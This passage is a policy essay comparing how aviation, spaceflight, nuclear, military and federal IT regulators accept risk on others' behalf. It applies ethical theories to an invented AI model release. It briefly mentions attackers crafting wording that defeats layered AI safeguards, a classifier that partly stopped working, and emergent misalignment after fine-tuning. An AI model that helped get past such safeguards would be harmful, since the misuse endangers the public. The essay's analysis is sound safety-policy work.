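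An authorising official can delegate the work of authorisation, but not the final decision. In NIST's glossary, a designated representative carries out and coordinates the process on the official's behalf. A Pentagon list of job tasks, DoD Cyber Exchange's *696B*, reserves the approval of authorisation packages for the "authorizing official only". If the official refuses, the system can't start, or must stop if it is already running.

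These officials often control the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. This gives them the power to fix problems, but also a reason to want the system running. The agency also largely sets its own tolerance for risk. *CA-6 Authorization* describes an optional safeguard, which is to add a second authorising official from another organisation. In the tax example, that official could come from one of the states.

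If a shared safeguard that an agency gets from someone else is too weak for a particular system, NIST has the system's owner either add protection or recommend that the authorising official accept more risk. A hospital that relies on a developer's filters could make the same choice, provided it knew how weak they were.

### Passengers and bystanders

US law lets the people aboard a private rocket accept the risk of the flight themselves, but it treats the other people the flight endangers differently. The company must tell passengers in writing about the known hazards, warn them that there may be unknown ones, describe the safety record of its type of vehicle, and state that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers can ask questions and must then sign a consent form. Congress has mostly barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating their safety,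 and in 2024 it extended that ban to January 2028.

People on the ground sign no consent to a rocket launch, so the government limits the risk to them. Part 450 of the FAA's regulations, adopted in 2020, limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to 1 in 10,000 per launch, and any one person's chance of death or serious injury to one in a million per launch. The company calculates the risk, but the FAA decides whether to license the launch, and the company can't fly without a licence even if everyone aboard has agreed to go.

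These limits apply to each launch, so the total risk depends on the number of launches. If 200 launches a year all reached the collective limit, the expected number of public casualties would be 200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. With 20,000 launches a year, it would be two a year, although every launch would still comply.

The FAA also regulates how much harm a failure could cause. A company can comply by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. Otherwise it must have a way to abort the flight safely, or a vehicle that has proved sufficiently reliable. A company with a new rocket therefore can't rely only on its own estimate that a crash into a city is unlikely.

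### One in a billion

For airliners, regulators set a limit of about one in a billion per flight-hour on any failure that would be catastrophic. The figure comes from the accident record. When regulators developed it, serious accidents happened about once in every million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in every 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally:

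1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

They called the figure of 100 arbitrary, but they used it to derive the limit for each failure from a limit on all failures combined. AI developers mostly decide on each danger separately, without setting a limit on the total.

Nobody can test an aircraft for long enough to confirm such a small number, because showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts and show that several parts would have to fail together to cause a catastrophe. A separate rule prohibits any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely engineers think that failure is.

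The FAA certifies each type of airliner, though it lets some of a manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf. This went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing assumed that pilots would react correctly to an unintended activation of the plane's new flight-control software, so it rated the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "catastrophic". That rating kept the hazard outside the strict limit for catastrophic ones and allowed the software to depend on a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

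### What Britain tolerates

In Britain, the limits for nuclear power came out of a public argument. After a long inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, its inspector recommended that the safety regulator publish guidance on tolerable risk, and the regulator did so in 1988. Its successor document from 2001, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, covers other industries too. It suggests these limits on a person's annual chance of death:

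| Level of risk | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Normally unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Between the two levels, a risk is tolerable only if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). British regulators, unlike ISO and IEC, distinguish "tolerable" from "acceptable". People put up with a tolerable risk in return for a benefit, and expect somebody to keep it under control and keep trying to reduce it. The upper limit alone would protect people poorly. If 20,000 people near a plant each faced a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, an average of two would die each year.

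Because an individual's risk can be tiny even when a disaster would kill thousands, the Office for Nuclear Regulation has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more. The total chance of such an accident at a site should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million. Inspectors use these figures as guides, but the legal test is still whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator must make the case for safety, and the regulator decides whether to grant a licence and can order a shutdown.

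### Whose signature counts

| Field | Who accepts or approves | Who else has a say | Who sets the limit | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons | An official whose seniority depends on the risk | The users, for high and serious risks | The accepting official, case by case | Nobody may use or test the system until its risk is acceptable |
| NASA | One manager | The technical authority, and those who speak for the people exposed | NASA's leaders | A specialist's refusal moves the decision up a level |
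| Federal computer systems | The authorising official | An outside official, if the agency wants one | Mostly the agency | The system can't operate |
| Commercial spaceflight | The FAA, for the public | Those aboard, for themselves | The FAA | No launch |
| Airliners | The FAA or its foreign counterparts | Manufacturer's employees, in checking compliance | The regulators | The type can't enter service |
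| British nuclear power | The Office for Nuclear Regulation | The public, when regulators consult on policy | The regulators | The plant can't operate |

In the first three fields, the government runs or buys the system, and an official accepts the risk on others' behalf. In the last three, a private company creates the risk, and its own acceptance is not enough. Norway's offshore rule is an exception, because operators write their own criteria for risk to third parties. A developer of general-purpose models is also a private company, but it has roughly the power of the federal authorising official, though no one has given it that office.

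Several features recur, though no field has all of them. More dangerous decisions go to more senior people, someone other than the project's advocate judges the evidence, and someone speaks for the people exposed. Governments publish the limits for private companies, so outsiders can argue about them. The activity also can't begin until someone with authority approves it, whereas releasing an AI model is normally lawful unless someone intervenes.

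### When nobody knows the probability

Numerical risk limits are a poor fit for AI. The firm that declined a safeguard had a model with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill at least 100 people, that risk is ten times the upper British target for a nuclear site. A regulator could publish the same target for AI, but estimates of a real model's risk might differ by a factor of a hundred, so companies would mostly argue about which estimate to believe.

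Aircraft engineers can support a claim that failure is very unlikely with the failure records of pumps, sensors and valves, but a neural network has no such parts. Suppose a developer has two safeguards that each let through one attack in fourteen. If they fail independently, about one attack in 200 gets past both. But attackers look for wording that defeats both at once, so the real figure could be much closer to one in fourteen.

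NASA recognises that the likelihood of deliberate attacks is difficult to estimate, and recommends estimating the chance of harm assuming that somebody attacks. AI developers can measure something similar by testing how often determined attempts at misuse succeed, and a public authority could limit that rate. The limit would not control the total number of successes, which also depends on the number of attempts. If one in 200 determined attempts succeeds, 10,000 attempts would produce about 50 successes.

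The ban on catastrophic single failures can also be applied without estimating a probability. An AI regulator could ask whether a model would still be safe enough if its filter stopped working, as Anthropic's classifiers partly did for eleven months. The FAA's rule on the consequences of a failure is harder to copy, because nobody can map where a model's harm might fall the way engineers map a rocket's debris. Ordinary numerical limits should work well for common harms such as wrong medical answers, which a hospital can count.

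A more senior person can be required to accept a more severe risk, even if its probability is unknown. The military's software rules rank functions by the damage they could do, their autonomy and whether the programme has finished its tests. A similar scheme could let a product manager accept the risk of clumsy answers but leave the decision on a model that can run research autonomously to the company's most senior executive. At Anthropic, the chief executive already decides on catastrophic risks, so there is little room to escalate further within the company. The military can refer a still more dangerous system to senior government officials, while an AI company would have to go to its board and then outside the company.

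### When the use and the victims are unknown

The military accepts risk for a specific configuration and event, and one system can need several acceptances for testing, demonstrations and service. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, but it has distinct forms of release. A developer could need separate acceptances to use a model internally, offer it through an interface, let customers fine-tune it and publish its weights. Each step exposes more people or removes some control. New uses would still appear after every step, so somebody would have to monitor them and reopen the decision, as the military does when accident reports reveal a new hazard.

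Of the practices in these fields, separating the advocate from the judge depends least on the technology. A specialist who doesn't report to the head of product can find a weak argument or an untested assumption without knowing the exact probability of disaster. She needs access to the evidence, enough skill to understand it, and a rule that gives her objection some effect. METR had the access and the skill in its better-equipped review of Anthropic, but its objections could not send a decision to anyone else. NASA's rule would be a modest improvement because it would send a disputed release to the board before launch. The EU's code of practice already separates risk assessment from the business that creates the risk, but it doesn't give the assessor the power to send a disputed decision to someone else.

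Representing the people exposed is much harder. Astronauts have a spokesperson because NASA knows who they are, and rocket passengers can sign a consent form. The hospital could appoint somebody to speak for patients who use its chatbot. But nobody can list the people a biological weapon might reach, so their only realistic representative is a public official like NASA's Administrator. Even then, an American official answers to Americans, so victims in other countries could be left unrepresented.

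NASA also has a procedure, which AI companies lack, for settling disputes between its units. If one unit thinks another is mishandling a shared risk, it can raise the matter through its own managers, up to an agency-wide council. A hospital that fears misuse of a developer's model has no management in common with the developer, so the nearest equivalent to the council is a government with authority over both.

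### When other companies change the model

Aviation offers the best precedent for fine-tuning. A company that makes a major change to somebody else's aircraft design generally needs a supplemental type certificate, and to get one it must show that the changed aircraft still meets the safety rules. The work required depends on how the change affects the aircraft, so a small device in the wrong place can need more work than a large new cabin. A similar rule for models would require a fine-tuner to repeat the relevant safety tests, however little computing power it had used.

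Requiring this of every firm that fine-tunes a chatbot on its house style would be excessive. The developer could automatically run a standard set of misuse tests on every model it fine-tunes for customers, and send a model for review only if its results get worse. This would probably have caught many of the failures in the emergent misalignment experiments, provided the tests were broader than the original eight questions.

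This arrangement does not work for open-weight models. The FAA can ground every aircraft of a type, as it did with the 737 MAX in March 2019, because it knows where the aircraft are and airlines obey it. Nobody can recall every downloaded copy of a model, so whoever judges an open-weight release has to consider before publication how hostile users might modify it.

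## What would make an acceptance legitimate

When the FAA licenses a rocket launch, it accepts a risk on behalf of people who have not agreed to it. An AI developer does much the same when it releases a model. If the FAA's decision is legitimate and the developer's isn't, something other than those people's consent must explain the difference. Philosophers and risk analysts have proposed several grounds for exposing other people to danger: the people exposed consent, the benefits exceed the harm, everyone takes part in a fair exchange of risks, nobody could reasonably object, or a public authority allows it.

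To compare these grounds, suppose a new model has an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping somebody start an epidemic that kills a million people. On average, that is 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths a year. The model also improves medical care and saves 500 lives a year, all among the 2 billion people who have access to it. The world's other 6 billion people get no benefit from it. If the epidemic is equally likely to kill anyone, each person's chance of dying in it is 1 in 80 million a year.

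### Consent

Consent is the most convincing ground for legitimacy, because the people at risk decide for themselves, but it gives each of them a veto. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that such vetoes would also paralyse ordinary life, producing "a society of stalemates". A woman could forbid her neighbours to drive because their cars might hit her, and they could forbid her to heat her house with coal. The developer of a general-purpose model would need 8 billion people to agree, and any one of them could stop the release.

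Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares two answers. John Harsanyi assumed that people would consider themselves equally likely to end up in anyone's position and would choose whatever was best on average. On that assumption they would accept the invented release, since the model is five times as likely to save them as to kill them. John Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst position was as good as possible. People choosing this way might well refuse a release that endangers those without access to modern medicine and gives them nothing. Hansson objects that imagined agreement works only if everybody uses the same rule for decisions about risk, in which case the rule justifies the decision and the agreement adds nothing.

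### Net benefit

The hypothetical release saves 500 lives a year and causes 100 deaths on average, so it easily passes a test of net benefit. Mainstream risk analysis works roughly this way, and it has the advantage of counting everyone's losses, which a company's own calculation may not do.

But the benefits and harms may fall on different people. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden exceed the total harm to health, but whose neighbours suffer all the harm and get little of the money. In the invented release, the 6 billion people without access can expect 75 of the 100 deaths and none of the 500 saved lives.

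Hansson also questions the use of averages for rare disasters. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because there are enough accidents for luck to even out. Luck doesn't even out for a rare catastrophe such as an epidemic that kills nobody in almost every year and a million people in the year it happens. Hansson argues that a nuclear war could not average out even if every human decision followed the same rule.

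Defenders of net benefit can reply that an average is still the best available guide to a single decision. That is reasonable, but so is giving a disaster extra weight, and no one can calculate how much it should get.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by others, a right that can be overridden. He then looks for a rule that would justify overriding it while still protecting the person exposed. If every risk had to bring her a greater benefit, she could ban nearly all traffic, because she gains nothing from strangers' driving. But if she may drive too, she and the strangers exchange similar risks and all of them gain.

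People can also exchange different risks. For example, a person may live near a factory whose products she never buys, and buy things from a factory near somebody else. Hansson also requires fairness, because a society could put its labourers in great danger and leave them only slightly better off than they would be outside it. He concludes that a person's exposure to a risk must be part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

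Drivers expose each other to similar risks, but an AI developer can expose a farmer with no internet connection to an epidemic, and the farmer can't expose the developer to anything comparable. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people into those a risk threatens, those who benefit and those who decide, and looks for troubling combinations of these roles. The farmer is at risk but neither benefits nor decides, while the developer does both.

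The developer's staff could catch the disease too, so the danger falls fairly evenly. The inequality is mainly in the benefits, and a government or a developer could partly correct it by paying for clinics and disease surveillance where people don't have the model. These would have to save more than 75 lives a year among the 6 billion before the release left those people better off, and probably many more before the exchange was fair.

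The weakness of Hansson's criterion is that it requires a judgement about a whole society. A developer could excuse almost any risk by pointing to everything AI might do for humanity, so someone without a stake in the answer has to decide whether the system is equitable. Hansson calls the criterion a preliminary proposal and does not specify who should decide.

### What each person could object to

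Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judge an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. They compare people's objections one at a time, so a million small conveniences can't add up to outweigh one person's death. They disagree about how to treat risk.

One version, ex ante contractualism, measures each person's claim by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Frick (2015) defended a form of it in *Contractualism and social risk*. On this view the developer may release the model, because each person with access has a much stronger claim than the farmer. She has a 1 in 4 million chance each year that the model will save her life, while the farmer faces a 1 in 80 million chance of death.

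Under this view, whether a policy is acceptable depends heavily on what people know about who will be harmed. Suppose a policy gives a million people a small convenience and kills ten of them. If nobody knows which ten, each person faces a risk of 1 in 100,000 and might think the convenience worth it. If a list of the ten names existed, each person on it could object that the policy would kill her, even though the number of deaths would be the same. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has implications most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge policies by their outcomes instead (the ex post view).

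Judging a risk by its outcomes, the ex post view, has the opposite problem. It seems to forbid air travel, because parts will sometimes fall from aircraft and kill people who never fly, and a death is a much graver loss than the inconvenience to any passenger of not being able to fly.

The ex post view is also hard to apply to a catastrophe that will probably never happen. If contractualists count the possible victim's death in full, her objection is as strong as that of a patient who would die without the model, so neither outweighs the other. If the model only saved office workers some time, her objection would easily outweigh theirs. If contractualists discount her death because it is unlikely, they largely return to the ex ante view.

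*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting by objective risk, the chance that exists in the world, rather than by what people know. A coin that has already landed under a cup is either heads or tails, and the 50 per cent reflects only the guesser's ignorance. Similarly, a finished AI model either contains a dangerous flaw or doesn't, so an estimated 1 in 10,000 risk of harm may partly reflect the developer's ignorance of a flaw that will certainly cause harm once the right conditions occur.

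Another objection to the ex ante view, raised in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that it can't explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices. If the risk was fair to each person beforehand, a victim seems to have no complaint once she is harmed, which most people would find hard to accept.

### A limit from a public authority

The case for a public authority is that people will keep disagreeing about these questions, and somebody has to decide under rules everyone can see. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Their brief argument relies mainly on Abrahamsen and Aven's point about incentives, but better incentives aren't enough to make an actor legitimate. An elected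 government has a further claim to legitimacy because people at risk can vote it out, but only if they are its citizens.

Under their proposal, the regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out which abilities and safeguards would keep the risk below that level. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to start an epidemic, and the model raises each one's chance of success by one in a million. The model adds 100 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, to the annual risk. If the limit is one in a million, safeguards must remove 99 per cent of the added risk. The developer can test for that directly, without a new debate about the chance of an epidemic every time it releases a model.

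The developer knows roughly how much the model helps, but a government's intelligence agencies know more about how many people are trying. Koessler and colleagues list this split among the reasons why estimates are so unreliable, together with the shortage of accident data and poor understanding of why AI systems fail. They admit other difficulties:

- A limit rewards companies for producing low estimates, so regulators may have to make their own.
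- A general-purpose model has countless effects, and a regulator must choose which ones count against its developer.
- People disagree about the value of a life, the claims of future generations and how cautious to be.

They therefore want thresholds to inform release decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve. That is sensible, but it leaves the regulator or company with considerable discretion.

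Copying a limit from another industry wouldn't avoid the disagreement. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. An accident from the invented release would be 100 times as likely as the loosest of these limits allows and would kill 1,000 times as many people. Dutch nuclear guidance requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely. A regulator might allow more risk from AI because the benefits are larger, but it would have to defend that choice in public.

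### The case for leaving it to developers

The same difficulties can also be used to argue for leaving the decision to developers. If nobody can say what the right limit is, perhaps the people who built the model and know its weaknesses should judge. They can also act faster. In the hypothetical release, each month of delay leads to about 42 deaths and prevents about 8 on average, so a slow regulator could do more harm than good. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, has argued that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort" because bad rules could slow innovation, according to Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*.

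The most serious argument for letting many companies decide separately is that no official can then control them all. A government that can forbid releases could favour loyal companies, or threaten to withhold a licence until a developer drops its restrictions on using the model for surveillance. The US government's treatment of Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry.

Spreading the decision among developers protects people from a bad government but exposes them to the least cautious developer, and one careless company is enough to cause an epidemic. Suppose ten developers could each release the same dangerous model, and each has a 90 per cent chance of correctly deciding not to. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

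A legislature can also limit the powers it gives a regulator. For example, it could let the regulator refuse a release on safety grounds but not seize a model or dictate its uses. The law could also keep the licensing agency separate from the agencies that buy AI, and require the licensing agency to publish its reasons and face appeals in court. These safeguards would work only if the government obeyed its own courts.

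A regulator that depends on AI developers for data and staff may also approve whatever they propose, as the FAA largely did with Boeing's assumptions about the 737 MAX. An agency with its own evaluators would be harder for developers to influence, but it would cost more and compete with them for the same experts.

### What people say they would accept

In the University of Queensland's survey of 933 Australians, compiled in November 2025, 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel reports that half would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only 23 per cent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When forced to choose, 74 per cent worried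 more about too little regulation and 26 per cent about too much.

Other polls found similar results. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64 per cent of Australians surveyed thought that, on balance, AI's risks to society were greater than its potential benefits, up from 52 per cent in 2024. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

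These answers don't settle the case of the invented release, because a 1 per cent risk is 100 times larger than 1 in 10,000. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a report on an earlier poll, also warns that people who answer in probabilities may not understand what the numbers imply and that wording could greatly change their answers.

The comparison with aviation is ambiguous too. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight and total deaths at about 150 a year. The invented model is arguably as safe, since its risk per person is 1 in 80 million a year and its average toll is 100 deaths a year. But two such models would cause an average of 200 deaths a year, and, unlike a plane crash, a failure of one model could kill a million people.

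Forecasters in Noetel's article put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 per cent. Spread evenly over 75 years, the lower figure is still about 1 in 3,700 a year for AI as a whole. MIT Sloan reports that experts in another survey gave five AI risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, even with practical safeguards in place. A regulator who saw a developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a single leading model would have good reason to ask the developer to justify its confidence.

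An authority that set a risk limit far looser than most people say they want would owe them an explanation, even though a poll is not consent and a majority can't waive the rights of the minority.

### People in other countries

An epidemic can also reach people in countries that have no say over the regulator. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, addressed this problem in 2001 for dangerous activities in general. Its articles, which appear in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), cover both likely significant harm and unlikely disasters. A state would have to do the following:

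1. Require its own authorisation before the activity starts, and again before any major change.
2. Assess the possible harm to other countries.
3. Notify the states at risk, share the technical information, and wait up to six months for their response before deciding.
4. Consult them in good faith if any of them asks.
5. Inform the people at risk, including foreigners, and find out their views.

The International Law Commission's articles on *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) require consultation with the states at risk but give them no veto. The commentary on the articles describes this as a balance, because it would be unfair to run the activity without consulting other countries, but a veto would let them block something important to the first country's economy. If the talks fail, the state where the activity takes place may go ahead, but it must take the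 others' interests into account, and they keep whatever legal rights they have. So under the articles, a state can allow a risk to another country's people without accepting it on their behalf.

Current AI policy falls well short of this standard. Neither the United States nor the EU requires prior permission to release a model or to move it from an interface to a public download, which would presumably count as a major change. Nearly 200 states might be entitled to notice of the hypothetical release, and a six-month wait is long in an industry where Anthropic reviews its risks every three to six months.

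The articles may not apply to AI. They cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences", and the commentary excludes harm that results from a later policy decision. For example, they cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, but not the risk that a government uses it in a war. A developer would say that a terrorist's decision to misuse a model is like the decision to go to war. The articles would fit better if an AI system damaged a foreign power station by itself, though even then a lawyer could dispute whether software has physical consequences.

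The articles are also not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them, but the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no agreement that came out of them. A government could adopt the same steps for AI without waiting for a treaty, starting with the countries most willing to reciprocate. The articles allow a government to withhold industrial and security secrets, provided it shares as much as it can.

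### Future people and irreversible harm

People who aren't born yet can't consent, vote or answer a survey, and no court could compensate them if the world were destroyed. If the 1 in 10,000 chance were of killing everybody, each living person's risk would also be 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 0.8 per cent over 80 years. Hansson reports that most proposed limits for a person's lifetime risk of death from one source are 1 in 100,000 or one in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He adds that people do accept these levels, which doesn't prove that they should. The epidemic that kills a million people gives each person a risk of one in a million over the same 80 years, so a limit on individual risk could allow it and still rule out the extinction risk by a wide margin.

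Including future people makes the net benefit test harder to pass. If 100 billion people would otherwise live after us, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year means an expected loss of 10 million future lives a year, which no plausible medical benefit could match. This result depends on a guess about the distant future and on whether never being born is a loss to anyone. Contractualists have particular trouble counting that loss, since a person who never exists can't object. They can more easily condemn damage that leaves later generations alive but worse off.

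Delay can also do irreversible harm, because people may die whom advanced AI would have saved. If the catastrophe in the Queensland question meant everyone's death, cutting the risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would save 360 million lives on average (4.5 per cent of 8 billion). A ten-year delay that achieved this cut would be worthwhile unless advanced AI could save more than 36 million lives a year during that time. About 60 million people die each year, so AI would have to prevent more than half of all deaths almost immediately. The case for waiting is much weaker if the delay reduces the risk only slightly.

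Many environmental treaties contain a precautionary principle, which lets a government act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it exists. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which the International Law Commission quotes, applies the principle to cost-effective measures against "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The principle would support requiring safeguards for an AI model on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't determine how much risk may remain.

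A more practical rule would be to avoid closing off choices. If a developer offers a model through an interface for a year before publishing the weights, it can learn from misuse and still decide not to publish them. People in 2060 will have no say in the first decision, but they are better off if somebody can still reverse it.

### One release on every ground

| Ground | May the developer release the invented model? | What would change the answer |
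|---|---|---|
| Consent | No, because 8 billion people can't all agree | A risk confined to people who can sign |
| Net benefit | Yes, with 500 lives saved for 100 lost | A chance above 1 in 2,000, or extra weight for disasters |
| Fair exchange | No, because 6 billion people bear the risk for nothing | A fair share of the benefits for them |
| Contractualism, by prospects | Yes, because those with access have the strongest claim | A benefit too small to outweigh the farmer's risk |
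| Contractualism, by outcomes | Unclear, since people die either way | A benefit that is only convenience, which would make it no |
| Public authority | Only with its permission, which limits in other industries suggest it would refuse | Far better safeguards, or a public case for a looser limit |

An underestimate of the chance could reverse both clear approvals. The model fails the net benefit test if the true chance is more than five times the estimate, and competent teams could easily disagree by more than that. Under the ex ante version of contractualism, the model would remain acceptable with a larger error, because the farmer's risk would have to rise about tenfold to match the gain to a person with access.

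The grounds for legitimate acceptance differ much less when the question is which version of a model to release. If a cheap filter would halve the risk without making the model less useful, leaving it out leads to more deaths on average, makes the exchange less fair, and gives everyone a reasonable objection. Someone who had agreed to the release with the filter would not have agreed to it without one. A regulator can therefore require the filter without choosing among these grounds.

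After every such improvement, a government that relies on net benefit would allow the model, while one that insists on a fair exchange would first want the 6 billion to get something in return. Reasonable people hold both views, and the developer has no special standing to choose between them. An elected government has some standing, because its citizens can replace it if they think it chose badly. But most of the 6 billion are citizens of other countries, and they would depend on their own governments to object.
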